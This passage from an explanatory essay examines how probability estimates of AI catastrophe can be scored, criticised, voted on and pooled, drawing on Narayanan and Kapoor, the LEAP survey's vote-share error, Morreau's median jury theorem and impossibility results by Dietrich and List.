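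The formula also shows how outcomes can be evidence about a probability that nobody can observe. If events of some kind happen with probability q, forecasts closer to q will get better Brier scores on average, even though the rule compares each forecast only with a 0 or a 1. Over a few events, however, luck can easily matter more than closeness to q.

A single outcome may provide almost no evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 1% probability, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave this outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the outcome favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. Someone who initially trusted both equally should now be about 52% confident that the 1% forecaster had the better number. Reaching 95% would take 31 independent non-events like this one. Checking the forecasts every year doesn't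 help, because the small yearly updates multiply to the same 1.1 by the deadline. If the catastrophe did happen, it would favour the 10% forecaster by 10 to 1.

Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts about elections don't work for extinction. Nobody would be around to calculate or receive a score after extinction, so forecasters would only face the penalty that applies if humanity survives. That penalty is smallest for a forecast of 0%, so forecasters who cared only about their score would report no risk of extinction, whatever they believed.

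A forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without strict safety rules and 5% with them, and the government will introduce the rules if experts publish a figure above 10%. If they publish a figure above 10%, the government acts and the risk is 5%. If they publish 10% or less, it doesn't act and the risk is 20%. No single figure would be right. The experts can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, one for each policy, although later events can test only the forecast for the policy that the government chose.

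A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is a particular problem for AI. If people were certain to divert any large asteroid heading for Earth, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still have to divert it. The risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything is easy to estimate. With AI there is no obvious equivalent of doing nothing, because people create the danger themselves, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to sell them.

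### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains a standard argument against basing policy on estimates of AI risk. It concerns extinction in particular, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they can't reasonably reject.
2. A probability can provide this justification only if it comes from similar past cases, from a reliable theory, or from a forecaster with proven skill.
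3. No past cases are similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
4. No theory is good enough to calculate the probability.
5. No one has proven skill at forecasting events like this.
6. Combining unjustified estimates doesn't produce a justified one.
7. So governments shouldn't base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by limiting their argument to public policy. They don't object to people forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results. They point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before accepting the number. They think governments likewise owe people an explanation, especially for burdensome policies such as restricting the open release of AI models. This standard is demanding, because governments often act on judgments that reasonable people dispute, such as whether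 another country is preparing for war.

The essay looks at several past cases that forecasters have tried using, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. It argues that none of these reveals much about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal makes a related point about deaths caused by AI so far. A trend line through them would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, and people are worried about future systems.

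Theory isn't a much better basis for an estimate. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far shakier than the physics of asteroids. Even a perfect estimate of the computing power wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

That leaves the judgment of individual forecasters, who disagree enormously. The essay cites a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, gave a figure too small to distinguish from zero on the report's graph. The estimates from these two subgroups differed by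 a factor of at least 100. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them for persuading others.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at predicting elections is evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that a habit of overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". Suppose F and G forecast two separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that it gives 1% to any event less likely than that. F is clearly the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of a better Brier score.

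These numbers are huge mostly because of the set-up. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so luck on the other 99 hides the difference between F and G. If F and G forecast the same events, this luck would affect both equally and cancel out. About 140,000 forecasts would then be enough with the logarithmic score. If they forecast only events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. The habit can be even easier to spot when the overestimates are large. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. The forecaster's estimates imply that about three will happen, but almost certainly none will. That result is about 20 times as likely if the true probability is one in a million as if it is 1%.

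People can detect exaggerated tail risks when they have hundreds of comparable events. They don't have that many for AI extinction. This is a serious problem, but it is the same problem as the lack of similar past cases, so the statistical argument adds little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in parts of the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. These are good reasons to be careful about whom a survey includes. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions have the burden of proof.

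Another of their reasons for suspecting that estimates are inflated is mistaken. They say that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of their range, because the logarithmic score puts no limit on the penalty for calling something nearly impossible when it then happens. But suppose someone thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible as the true probability. The answer with the best expected score is the mean, 5.05%, as a note to the essay implies. Although this is far above 0.1%, it isn't inflated, because it is the credence this person ought to have given their uncertainty.

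The essay argues that combining estimates can't help if forecasters share the same biases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses the same argument against Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign", and against pooled estimates, which she describes as many baseless numbers turned into one. (She also turns Hubinger's ten-year time frame into a 2030 deadline.) Averaging can't remove a shared bias, but it can reduce the errors that people make separately, so pooling is useless only if the individual estimates contain no information. The disagreement between forecasters shows that many of them must be far from the right answer, if there is one, but it doesn't show that their estimates contain no information.

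In one of several early replies to the essay, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how rational people assign and update credences. This isn't quite fair, since they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that these particular probabilities have too little support. A better Bayesian reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk by ignoring the numbers. If it rejects an expensive precaution, it is acting as though the risk were too small to justify the cost.

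In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends using probabilities for long-run, unique or rare events. Hickman, who works for the forecasting website Metaculus but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement other tools such as scenario planning. This is a good reason to ask people for numbers, since "a real risk" is too vague to check or compare. But success at predicting AI progress might not carry over to predicting extinction, so the argument doesn't show that anyone's number for extinction is accurate.

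Another reader, commenting under the essay, raises what may be the best objection. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. The commenter asks how anyone can be confident about that if the risk is too uncertain to support restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor promise an argument in a later instalment. The objection has less force against their more modest recommendation that governments should choose policies that do some good across a wide range of possible risks.

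Narayanan later co-authored the first LEAP report. This is consistent with the essay, which supports forecasting milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects because those forecasts can build a track record. LEAP's first three rounds mostly covered such milestones. A later round, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, also covered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

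### Predicting what other forecasters will say

When nobody can check a forecast against the truth, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting each other's estimates. This gives forecasters a definite target that organisers can check within days. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 extinction tournament also used it.

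The method assumes that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no better way than this to predict what other forecasters will say. If both assumptions hold, a forecaster's best strategy is to investigate the question properly and assume that the others are doing the same. These assumptions are plausible for Covid-19 policies, because there is plenty of data to study.

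For AI extinction, both assumptions are doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that more work may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence, and that forecasters can now look up the tournament's published medians. If forecasters all expect each other to say 3%, they can all say 3% and score very well. The same is true of 30%, so a panel could become more unanimous without learning anything.

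Even when reciprocal scoring works, it doesn't measure a person's own view. The member of the panel of five who puts the risk at 60% might know the others well enough to predict correctly that their median is 3.5%. The results would then leave out the 60% unless the organisers asked for it separately.

### How LEAP turned a vote share into a probability

When an event is vague, it can be useful to let a future panel decide what happened. Murphy and colleagues did this in LEAP's first round with a question about the general speed of AI progress, which described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle basic research tasks and about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.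 The moderate scenario is in between.

Experts in the survey predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. They were not asked how likely each scenario was. On average, they predicted that 23% would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

The first version of the report, released in November 2025, presented these figures as probabilities, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The press reported this, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* presented the result as the experts' judgment of technology leaders' timelines.

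Bouchard noticed the mistake and compared it to confusing a candidate's expected vote share with the probability that the candidate wins. A forecaster who expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote might give him a 70% or 90% chance of winning the election, depending on how sure the forecaster is about the vote share. Similarly, a person who expects 30% of panelists to choose "slow" would answer 30% whether they were 51% or 99% sure of that figure.

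The institute corrected the report after further discussion with titotal, who recounts this in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The relation between the two numbers is simple enough to write down. Let q be an expert's credence that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panelists the expert thinks will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and b the share who will choose it anyway if it isn't. LEAP scored answers to this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is the expected share:

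expected share = q × a + (1 − q) × b

This equals q for every expert only if a is 100% and b is 0%, meaning the future panel is unanimous and correct. titotal gives an example with a panel of 57 people and an expert whose credence in rapid progress is 23%. The expert thinks 49 panelists will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will choose it otherwise. The expected number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, so the expert should answer 37%. (titotal's own figures are slightly lower, at 20 people and 35%.)

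The problem is worse in the other direction, when a reader tries to work out an expert's credence from their answer. Suppose an expert answered 23%:

| If progress is rapid, share choosing "rapid" | If it isn't, share choosing "rapid" | Credence implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 86% (49 of 57) | 23% (13 of 57) | about 0% |

Under titotal's assumptions about the panel, someone who thinks rapid progress is practically impossible would answer 23%. The survey didn't ask experts what they expected of the panel, so nobody can convert their answers into credences.

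Asking which answer will be the most common would have come closer. Suppose a future panel of 101 people chooses between "rapid" and "not rapid", and each person independently has a 60% chance of being correct. By the calculation in the previous section, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. An expert with a credence of 23% should then give a probability of 24% that the majority will say "rapid", but should expect 45% of the panel to say it. The vote share is further from the expert's credence because it includes all the individual mistakes, most of which the majority verdict filters out. The majority is this accurate only if the panelists are independent and better than chance, as Condorcet also assumed. titotal calculates that if the panel as a whole has a 90% chance of recognising rapid progress and a 20% chance of seeing it when it isn't there, the same expert should answer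 36%.

Correcting the report couldn't fully fix the result, because many respondents may have misread the question too. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having answered the wrong question. The answers behind the 23% are probably a mix of predicted vote shares and ordinary credences. Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress, so it may have raised people's expectations. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, replied that "best matching" allows for even slower progress.

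The institute asked such an indirect question because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, and a panel vote gives researchers something definite to score. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn person called Bob who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Karger's point was that Bob can still give a useful answer if asked what his peers will say. Karger also pointed out that this was a single question and that the report's main findings don't depend on it, and titotal accepts both points.

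titotal's reply is that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If Bob says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may think rapid progress is a coin toss, or he may think the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggests asking several questions instead: how likely each scenario is, how likely each is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. Researchers can't score the first of these, but it is the one most readers want answered.

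A future panel would add little for most catastrophes, because people can count deaths without a panel. It would be more useful for an outcome like permanent disempowerment, where people could disagree for years about whether humanity had lost control of its future. Even then, its verdict would be informative only if the panelists were still free to say that humanity had lost control.

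## Votes on whether the risk passes a threshold

A group can also vote on whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least some threshold t, such as 5%, rather than on whether the catastrophe will happen. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely can still vote yes if they think the risk is at least t. Hubinger's "more than 10%" counts as a yes at 10% and at every lower threshold, but it doesn't settle the vote at 20%, so the organisers would have to ask Hubinger again.

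### What the majority reveals about the median

If the number of voters is odd and everyone votes sincerely, a majority votes yes exactly when the median credence is at least t. This follows because, when the credences of 2k + 1 voters are listed from lowest to highest, the median is number k + 1.

- If the median is at least t, so are the k credences that come after it. That makes at least k + 1 yes votes, which is a majority.
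- If the median is below t, so are the k credences that come before it. That makes at least k + 1 no votes.

One vote therefore reveals one bit of information about the median, namely which side of t it is on. A series of votes can locate it as precisely as anyone likes. The panel of five from the first section, with credences of 0.1%, 1%, 6%, 20% and 60%, would vote no at 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%, and yes at 3.1%, 4.7% and 5.5%. After seven votes, an outsider would know that the median is between 5.5% and 6.25%. (With an even number of voters, any threshold between the two middle credences produces a tie.)

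The panel's verdict depends entirely on the threshold:

| Threshold | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 5 | passes |
| above 0.1%, up to 1% | 4 | passes |
| above 1%, up to 6% | 3 | passes |
| above 6%, up to 20% | 2 | fails |
| above 20%, up to 60% | 1 | fails |
| above 60% | 0 | fails |

Someone could make the panel sound worried by asking whether the risk passes 5%, or calm by asking whether it passes 7%. How to choose the threshold is a policy question, which a later section discusses.

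The vote tallies can be used to calculate the panel's mean credence. Multiplying the width of each range by the share of yes votes in it, and adding the results, gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 + 14 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.2, or 17.4%. The same method works for any group. Readers can therefore work out both the mean and the median from a survey that reports the share of people above each of many thresholds, but only the median if it reports just which thresholds won a majority.

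The Victorian statistician Francis Galton had a shortcut for finding a group's median that needs only two thresholds. *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, describes how a committee could use it to settle the size of a grant. Members raise their hands for a sum below A, between A and B, or above B. If their preferred sums follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the committee can calculate the median from the three counts.

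Estimating a group's median from two threshold votes by assuming a bell curve is risky for small probabilities, because the result depends on which quantity is assumed to follow the curve. Suppose 31% of a group put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and 16% put it above 20%. The median is 7.3% if the percentages follow a bell curve and 2.9% if the logarithms of the odds do. A third vote, on whether the risk is above 5%, would show which estimate is closer.

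### Cranks and well-informed minorities

A threshold vote ignores how far people are from the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a member who puts the risk at 6% counts as much as one who puts it at 60%. Galton thought this was an advantage, because the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". He had studied a competition at a 1906 cattle fair, where people guessed the weight of meat on an ox and the median guess was within 0.8% of the truth. Galton (1907) argued separately, in a letter to *Nature*, that the verdict of a ballot has to be the median, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He proposed that juries use the median to set damages.

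Galton pointed out that removing one person from a group moves the median by only half a place in the ranking. In a small, divided group, that can still change the median a lot. If the member at 60% left the panel of five, the median would fall from 6% to 3.5%, and the mean would fall further, from 17.4% to 6.8%.

A threshold vote also gives people less reason to exaggerate. If the panel published its mean, the member at 20% could raise it to exactly 20% by claiming 33%. In a threshold vote, that member can't do better than answering honestly, at least if they only want the verdict to match their own view.

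The drawback of voting is that a minority has no more influence when it is right. Suppose 40 of 101 experts have seen a confidential test result that justifies a credence of 50%, and the other 61, who haven't seen it, are at 1%. A vote on whether the risk is at least 5% fails by 61 to 40, though it would have passed by 101 to 0 if everyone had seen the result. The mean credence, 20.4%, does reflect the result, but it would be just as high if the 40 had reached 50% by misreading a rumour.

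If the organisers know who is better informed, they can give those people extra votes, and the result then depends on whether the weighted median passes the threshold. Doubling the votes of the members at 20% and 60% would raise the panel's weighted median from 6% to 20%. More often nobody knows in advance who is better informed, and it's better for people to share their evidence before voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on jury theorems argues that deliberation usually improves individual judgments, although it can also spread misleading evidence or let a bad opinion leader dominate.

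Galton's contest to guess an ox's weight doesn't show that the median works well when only a minority is informed, because most of the entrants may have been informed. One of Galton's readers, F. H. Perry-Coste, suspected that most were butchers, farmers or others who worked with cattle. Galton thought that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, but admitted that he had no facts to test this.

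### When is the median likely to be right?

The philosopher Michael Morreau proved a jury theorem for medians in 2021. It applies when people sort something into ordered grades, such as "below 0.1%", "0.1% to 1%", "1% to 10%", "10% to 50%" and "above 50%", and one of the grades is correct. Each voter has some chance of choosing the correct grade, some chance of choosing one that is too high, and some chance of choosing one that is too low. Morreau calls the difference between the last two chances the voter's bias. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theorem, the median grade becomes more likely to be correct as an odd-sized group grows, and its chance of being correct approaches 100%, provided that three conditions hold whichever grade is correct:

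1. The voters choose independently.
2. They all have the same chances of each grade.
3. Their bias is smaller than their chance of being correct.

The third condition means that, on average, fewer than half of the voters grade too high and fewer than half grade too low. To see this, let c, h and l be the chances of a correct, too high and too low grade, which add up to 1. If h is larger than l, the condition is h − l < c, and adding h + l to both sides gives 2h < 1. The median is too high only if more than half of the voters grade too high, which becomes very unlikely in a large group. In effect, this is Condorcet's theorem applied to two threshold votes, one at the bottom of the correct grade and one at the top.

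The median vote can be likely to be correct even when each voter is usually wrong. If each voter is correct 10% of the time, too high 47% and too low 43%, the median is correct about 65% of the time with 101 voters and 97% with 1,001. Morreau wrote in a seminar abstract, *11 June 2018, Computational Social Choice Seminar, Michael Morreau* (ILLC, 2018), that 6,000 voters, the quorum of the ancient Athenian assembly, can be enough even when each is very unlikely to be right. If voters are equally likely to be too high or too low, 6,001 voters who are each correct only 2.5% of the time have a correct median about 95% of the time.

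The conditions must hold whichever grade is correct, because a group that knows nothing can still be right when the correct grade is in the middle. Suppose 101 people pick one of the five grades at random. Their median will be the middle grade, "1% to 10%", about 96% of the time. The group will look wise if that grade is correct, but its median will almost certainly be wrong if the correct grade is "below 0.1%".

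The theorem is therefore hardest to apply at very low probabilities, as the encyclopedia notes for extreme values generally. Voters can't choose anything below the lowest grade, so if that grade is correct, every error is too high, and the theorem requires each voter to have more than a 50% chance of choosing correctly. Dividing the lowest grade into finer ones doesn't help. If 60% of people would choose a grade above 0.1%, they will still do so when the form also includes "below 0.01%", and adding voters makes the median more likely to be too high.

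The median depends on how often people guess too high, not on how far they overshoot. Suppose the evidence supports 0.1%, and three people say 0.001%, 0.1% and 10%. The upward error is about a hundred times the downward one in percentage points, so it raises the mean to 3.4%, but the median is still 0.1%. The median therefore works well if people are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. It fails if most of them treat 1% as the smallest number worth writing down.

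There is reason to worry about this for AI catastrophe. The two wordings in the extinction survey that Bouchard described produced medians on opposite sides of 1%, so a threshold vote at 1% would presumably have passed with one wording and failed with the other. Most people must have erred in the same direction under at least one wording. Morreau's theorem also requires a correct grade. Perhaps the evidence on AI catastrophe is good enough to support "1% to 10%" over the grades on either side, even if it can't support 6% over 7%. But people who doubt that the evidence supports any probability will doubt this too.

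Grades in words add another complication, because people use them differently. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, imagine a panel of two, Mr Queasy and Ms Breezy. Queasy says there is a "good chance" of anything above 35%. Breezy saves "good chance" for 60% or more and calls anything up to 38% "unlikely". They compare two threats:

| | Queasy | Breezy | Mean credence | Combined grade |
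|---|---|---|---|---|
| First threat | 36%, "good chance" | 61%, "good chance" | 48.5% | "good chance" |
| Second threat | 62%, "good chance" | 37%, "unlikely" | 49.5% | "tossup" |

The panel ranks the first threat higher, although its members' credences are slightly higher for the second.

Lyon and Morreau then simulated larger panels that had to pick the most probable events from a list. Panels that gave exact probabilities did only slightly better than panels that gave grades. Surprisingly, agreeing on what the grades meant could make a panel much worse. One possible reason is that a shared threshold can hide the difference between two probabilities. If 101 people all put one danger at 8% and another at 20%, and all use a threshold of 5%, both dangers get 101 yes votes. If their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the first gets about 8 yes votes and the second about 20. Varied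 thresholds therefore help with ranking dangers, but someone who wants to know whether a particular risk is at least 5% still has to specify 5% in the question.

### Five routes at 4% each

Suppose a panel lists five routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a war fought with automated weapons. It counts only the first route to occur, so the routes don't overlap. Every member gives each route a probability of 4%, and therefore gives a 20% probability to a catastrophe by one of the five. If the panel votes on whether each probability is at least 5%, its members unanimously vote no on every individual route but yes on a catastrophe by one of the five.

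These votes are consistent, since five numbers below 5% can add up to anything below 25%. But if someone reads "the probability is below 5%" as "this won't happen" and rules out each route, the panel appears to believe that a catastrophe is a real danger even though none of the ways it could happen is. A government that prepared only for routes that passed would prepare for nothing. The result also depends on how the panel divides the risk into routes, because merging any two would produce one at 8%, which passes.

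Votes on separate routes can be even more misleading when the members disagree. Suppose five members each give 50% to a different route and 0% to the other four. The group then votes 4 to 1 that each route falls below the threshold, although every member puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%.

Philosophers call this problem the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, someone who believes every claim with a probability above 99% will believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which the person knows is false.

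### Can any rule turn credences into beliefs?

Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, asked whether a cleverer rule could avoid the paradox. They considered rules that take one person's credences in a list of claims and decide which claims the person believes, and they set four conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every coherent set of credences. This excludes rules that break down in awkward cases like the lottery.
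- **Consistency and completeness.** The beliefs don't contradict each other, and for every claim on the list the person believes either it or its negation. This excludes contradictions and also suspending judgment.
- **Propositionwise independence.** Whether the person believes a claim depends only on their credence in that claim. This excludes looking at the other four routes when deciding about the first.
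- **Certainty preservation.** If all the credences are already 0% or 100%, the beliefs match them. This excludes rules that ignore the credences.

Dietrich and List proved that no rule meets all four conditions, except when the claims are barely connected. The proof turns a rule for beliefs into a rule for voting. It supposes that a group votes yes or no on every claim, and it treats the share of people who accept a claim as if it were a credence. A rule for beliefs that met the four conditions would turn these shares into collective judgments, and the resulting voting rule would meet conditions much like those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. By a theorem of Arrow's type, the voting rule must copy one person, the dictator. But the shares don't record who voted for what, so the rule cannot copy any particular person.

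At least one condition must be dropped, and the five routes illustrate the drawback of dropping each. Dropping completeness would leave the panel with no beliefs about the routes at all, even though completeness seems the easiest condition to drop because having no opinion isn't irrational. If the panel's beliefs must still be consistent and include every claim on the list that follows from them, the only rule left is to believe exactly those claims that have a credence of 100%.

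A second option is to stop requiring people to believe what follows from their beliefs. A high enough threshold then guarantees consistency. Let k be the size of the largest set of claims on the list that can't all be true but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. Dietrich and List show that beliefs are consistent if the threshold is above (k − 1)/k, or if it equals (k − 1)/k and a claim has to exceed it. For the five routes, the largest such set is "some route will happen" together with the five denials, so k is 6 and the threshold is 5/6, or 83.3%. The panel would believe that each route won't happen, because its credence in each denial is 96%. It would have no belief about whether a catastrophe will happen by some route, because its credence that none will is only 80%. With 99 routes, the threshold would have to be 99%.

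Dietrich and List think the most palatable option is to give up independence and look at the claims together. One such rule picks the consistent and complete set of answers that is closest to the credences, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. For the five routes, saying no to everything gives a total distance of 5 × 0.04 + 0.20, or 0.40. Saying yes to one route, and therefore to "some route", gives 0.96 + 4 × 0.04 + 0.80, or 1.92. So the panel ends up believing that there will be no catastrophe. This is perfectly consistent, but the 20% has disappeared, just as it does in a vote on "it will happen". (Other rules settle some claims first and deduce the rest, which a later section examines for risk estimates.)

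The remaining options are worse. Giving up certainty preservation typically leaves only rules that produce the same beliefs whatever the credences are. Restricting which credences the rule must handle doesn't help a panel whose credences fall outside the permitted range.

Consistency is the condition that a cautious panel is most likely to break. Suppose the panel accepts that a danger will happen if its probability is at least 5%, and that it won't happen if the probability of safety is above 95%. The panel then accepts that at least one of the five routes will happen, but also that each of them won't. Dietrich and List suggest that a contradiction is less blatant when it involves more claims, and this one involves six. A 5% threshold for both danger and safety would be much worse, because the panel would accept both "some route will happen" at 20% and "no route will happen" at 80%. To prevent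 this, Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, require the thresholds for a claim and its negation to add up to more than 100%.

### From many people's credences to one group's beliefs

With several people, there are more rules to choose from. A group could average its members' credences and then apply a threshold, hold a threshold vote on every claim, or give some members a veto. Wang and Kim (2023), in *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs*, proved that this freedom doesn't help much. They keep universal domain and independence, so the group's belief in a claim may depend on everyone's credences in that claim but on nothing else. They also require the group to believe a claim if everyone is certain of it and not to believe it if everyone is certain it's false. Three results follow:

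1. If the group must also believe whatever follows from its beliefs, the only possible rules are oligarchies. Some fixed set of members decides, and the group believes a claim exactly when all of those members are 100% certain of it.
2. If the rule must also treat everyone equally, the oligarchy has to include the whole group. One person at 99.9% is enough to stop the group from believing something that everyone else is certain of.
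3. If the group's beliefs must instead be consistent and complete, no rule works.

These results depend on how closely the claims are linked. The first requires a chain of inferences from any claim on the list to any other, where each inference can use further claims on the list as assumptions. It also requires a technical condition that fails only for lists built from unrelated claims using only "not" and "if and only if". The second and third need weaker links. The five routes and "some route" are linked closely enough for all three results, because any one route excludes the others, and "some route" together with the denial of four routes implies the fifth.

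If a group drops only the demand for complete answers, it has to require certainty for belief, just as a single person would. To use a lower standard, it has to give up independence or accept that its beliefs won't include everything that follows from them.

A panel can also avoid the conversion by reporting what it voted on. It can say, "We put each route below 5% and all of them together above 5%," which is consistent and doesn't commit anyone to believing that anything will or won't happen. If a decision requires a single yes or no, the panel can vote only on the overall risk. These impossibility results don't apply to a single claim and its negation, so a threshold vote on that claim can't produce a contradiction.

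## Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds and multiplying evidence

A panel that wants to publish a probability instead of a verdict has to choose a pooling rule. For the panel of five, the mean is 17.4% and the geometric mean of odds is 4.5%, and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. As with rules for turning credences into beliefs, philosophers and statisticians usually compare pooling rules by proving which conditions each one meets. Some conditions concern how the group should treat its members' opinions, and others how it should learn from evidence.

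### Why the theorem for the mean needs three outcomes

Two conditions lead to linear pooling, with or without equal weights:

- **Eventwise independence.** The group's probability for an event depends only on the members' credences in that event.
- **Unanimity preservation.** If all members have the same credences about everything on the panel's list, the group adopts them.

If there are more than two possible outcomes, linear pooling rules are the only ones that meet both conditions. The mathematicians János Aczél and Carl Wagner published this theorem in 1980, and the statistician Kevin McConway published it in 1981. Dietrich and List also state it.

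To see why, suppose a panel considers extinction, a catastrophe with survivors, and no catastrophe.

1. The group's probabilities for extinction and for a catastrophe with survivors must add up to its probability for a catastrophe of either kind.
2. By independence, the first depends only on the members' credences in extinction, the second only on their credences in a catastrophe with survivors, and the third only on the sums of the two.
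3. So it can't matter whether one adds each member's two credences and then pools, or pools first and then adds. In symbols, D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y are lists of the members' credences and D is the pooling formula. (Unanimity ensures that the same formula applies to every event.)
4. The only formulas that always do this without producing negative probabilities are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with no negative weights. Unanimity then makes the weights add up to 1.

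This argument doesn't apply if the only question is "catastrophe or not", because there are no separate catastrophes whose probabilities need to be added. The group's two probabilities only have to sum to 100%, and both the geometric mean of odds and the median meet that requirement. Both also depend only on the credences in catastrophe, and give 10% when everyone says 10%. So for the question most surveys ask, the theorem gives no reason to prefer 17.4% to 4.5% or 6%.

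With three outcomes, the rules can give different answers. Suppose two experts both put an AI catastrophe at 10%. One gives 9% to deliberate misuse and 1% to a loss of control, and the other gives 1% and 9%. Geometric pooling over the three outcomes gives each route √(9% × 1%), or 3%, and gives no catastrophe 90%. These add up to 96%, and rescaling them to 100% leaves 6.25% for a catastrophe, although both experts said 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* gives a similar example with two forecasters who agree on a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy.

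An organiser could therefore lower the geometric pool by asking about routes separately. Dietrich and List say protection against such manipulation is a practical advantage of independence. But linear pooling has a drawback too, because it must give each member the same weight for every event. Suppose a biologist gives 6% to an engineered pandemic and 1% to a loss of control, while an engineer gives 1% and 6%. Both give 93% to neither happening. If the panel trusts only the biologist about pandemics and only the engineer about loss of control, its probabilities add up to 105%.

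Another argument for the mean does apply to a yes-or-no question. It uses an identity about squared errors, which Elkin and Pettigrew call the Diversity Prediction Theorem:

(mean − truth)² = average of (credence − truth)² − average of (credence − mean)²

The last term is the variance of the credences. To derive the identity, write each member's error as their distance from the mean plus the mean's distance from the truth, then square and average. The cross terms vanish because distances from the mean add up to zero. For a yes-or-no event, the squared errors are Brier scores (lower is better). For the panel of five, they are:

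| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the five members | 0.081 | 0.732 |
| Variance of their credences | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Score of the mean, 17.4% | 0.030 | 0.682 |
| Score of the geometric pool, 4.5% | 0.002 | 0.911 |

The mean beats the members' average score by 0.050 whether or not there is a catastrophe. The geometric pool scores much better than the mean if there is no catastrophe, but worse than the members' average if there is one.

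This guarantee only compares the mean with a member picked at random. Any answer between 14.4% and 28.4% would also score better than such a member would on average, whether or not a catastrophe happened. More disagreement doesn't necessarily make a panel more accurate. If the member at 60% moved to 90% and no catastrophe happened, the variance would more than double, but the mean's score would worsen from 0.030 to 0.055.

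### When everyone sees the same evidence

The main theoretical argument for geometric pooling is that it is externally Bayesian, a condition Albert Madansky proposed in 1964. Suppose everyone in a group sees some new evidence and agrees on how strongly it favours a catastrophe. The members could update their credences and then pool them, or they could pool first and then update the group's probability. An externally Bayesian rule always gives the same answer either way.

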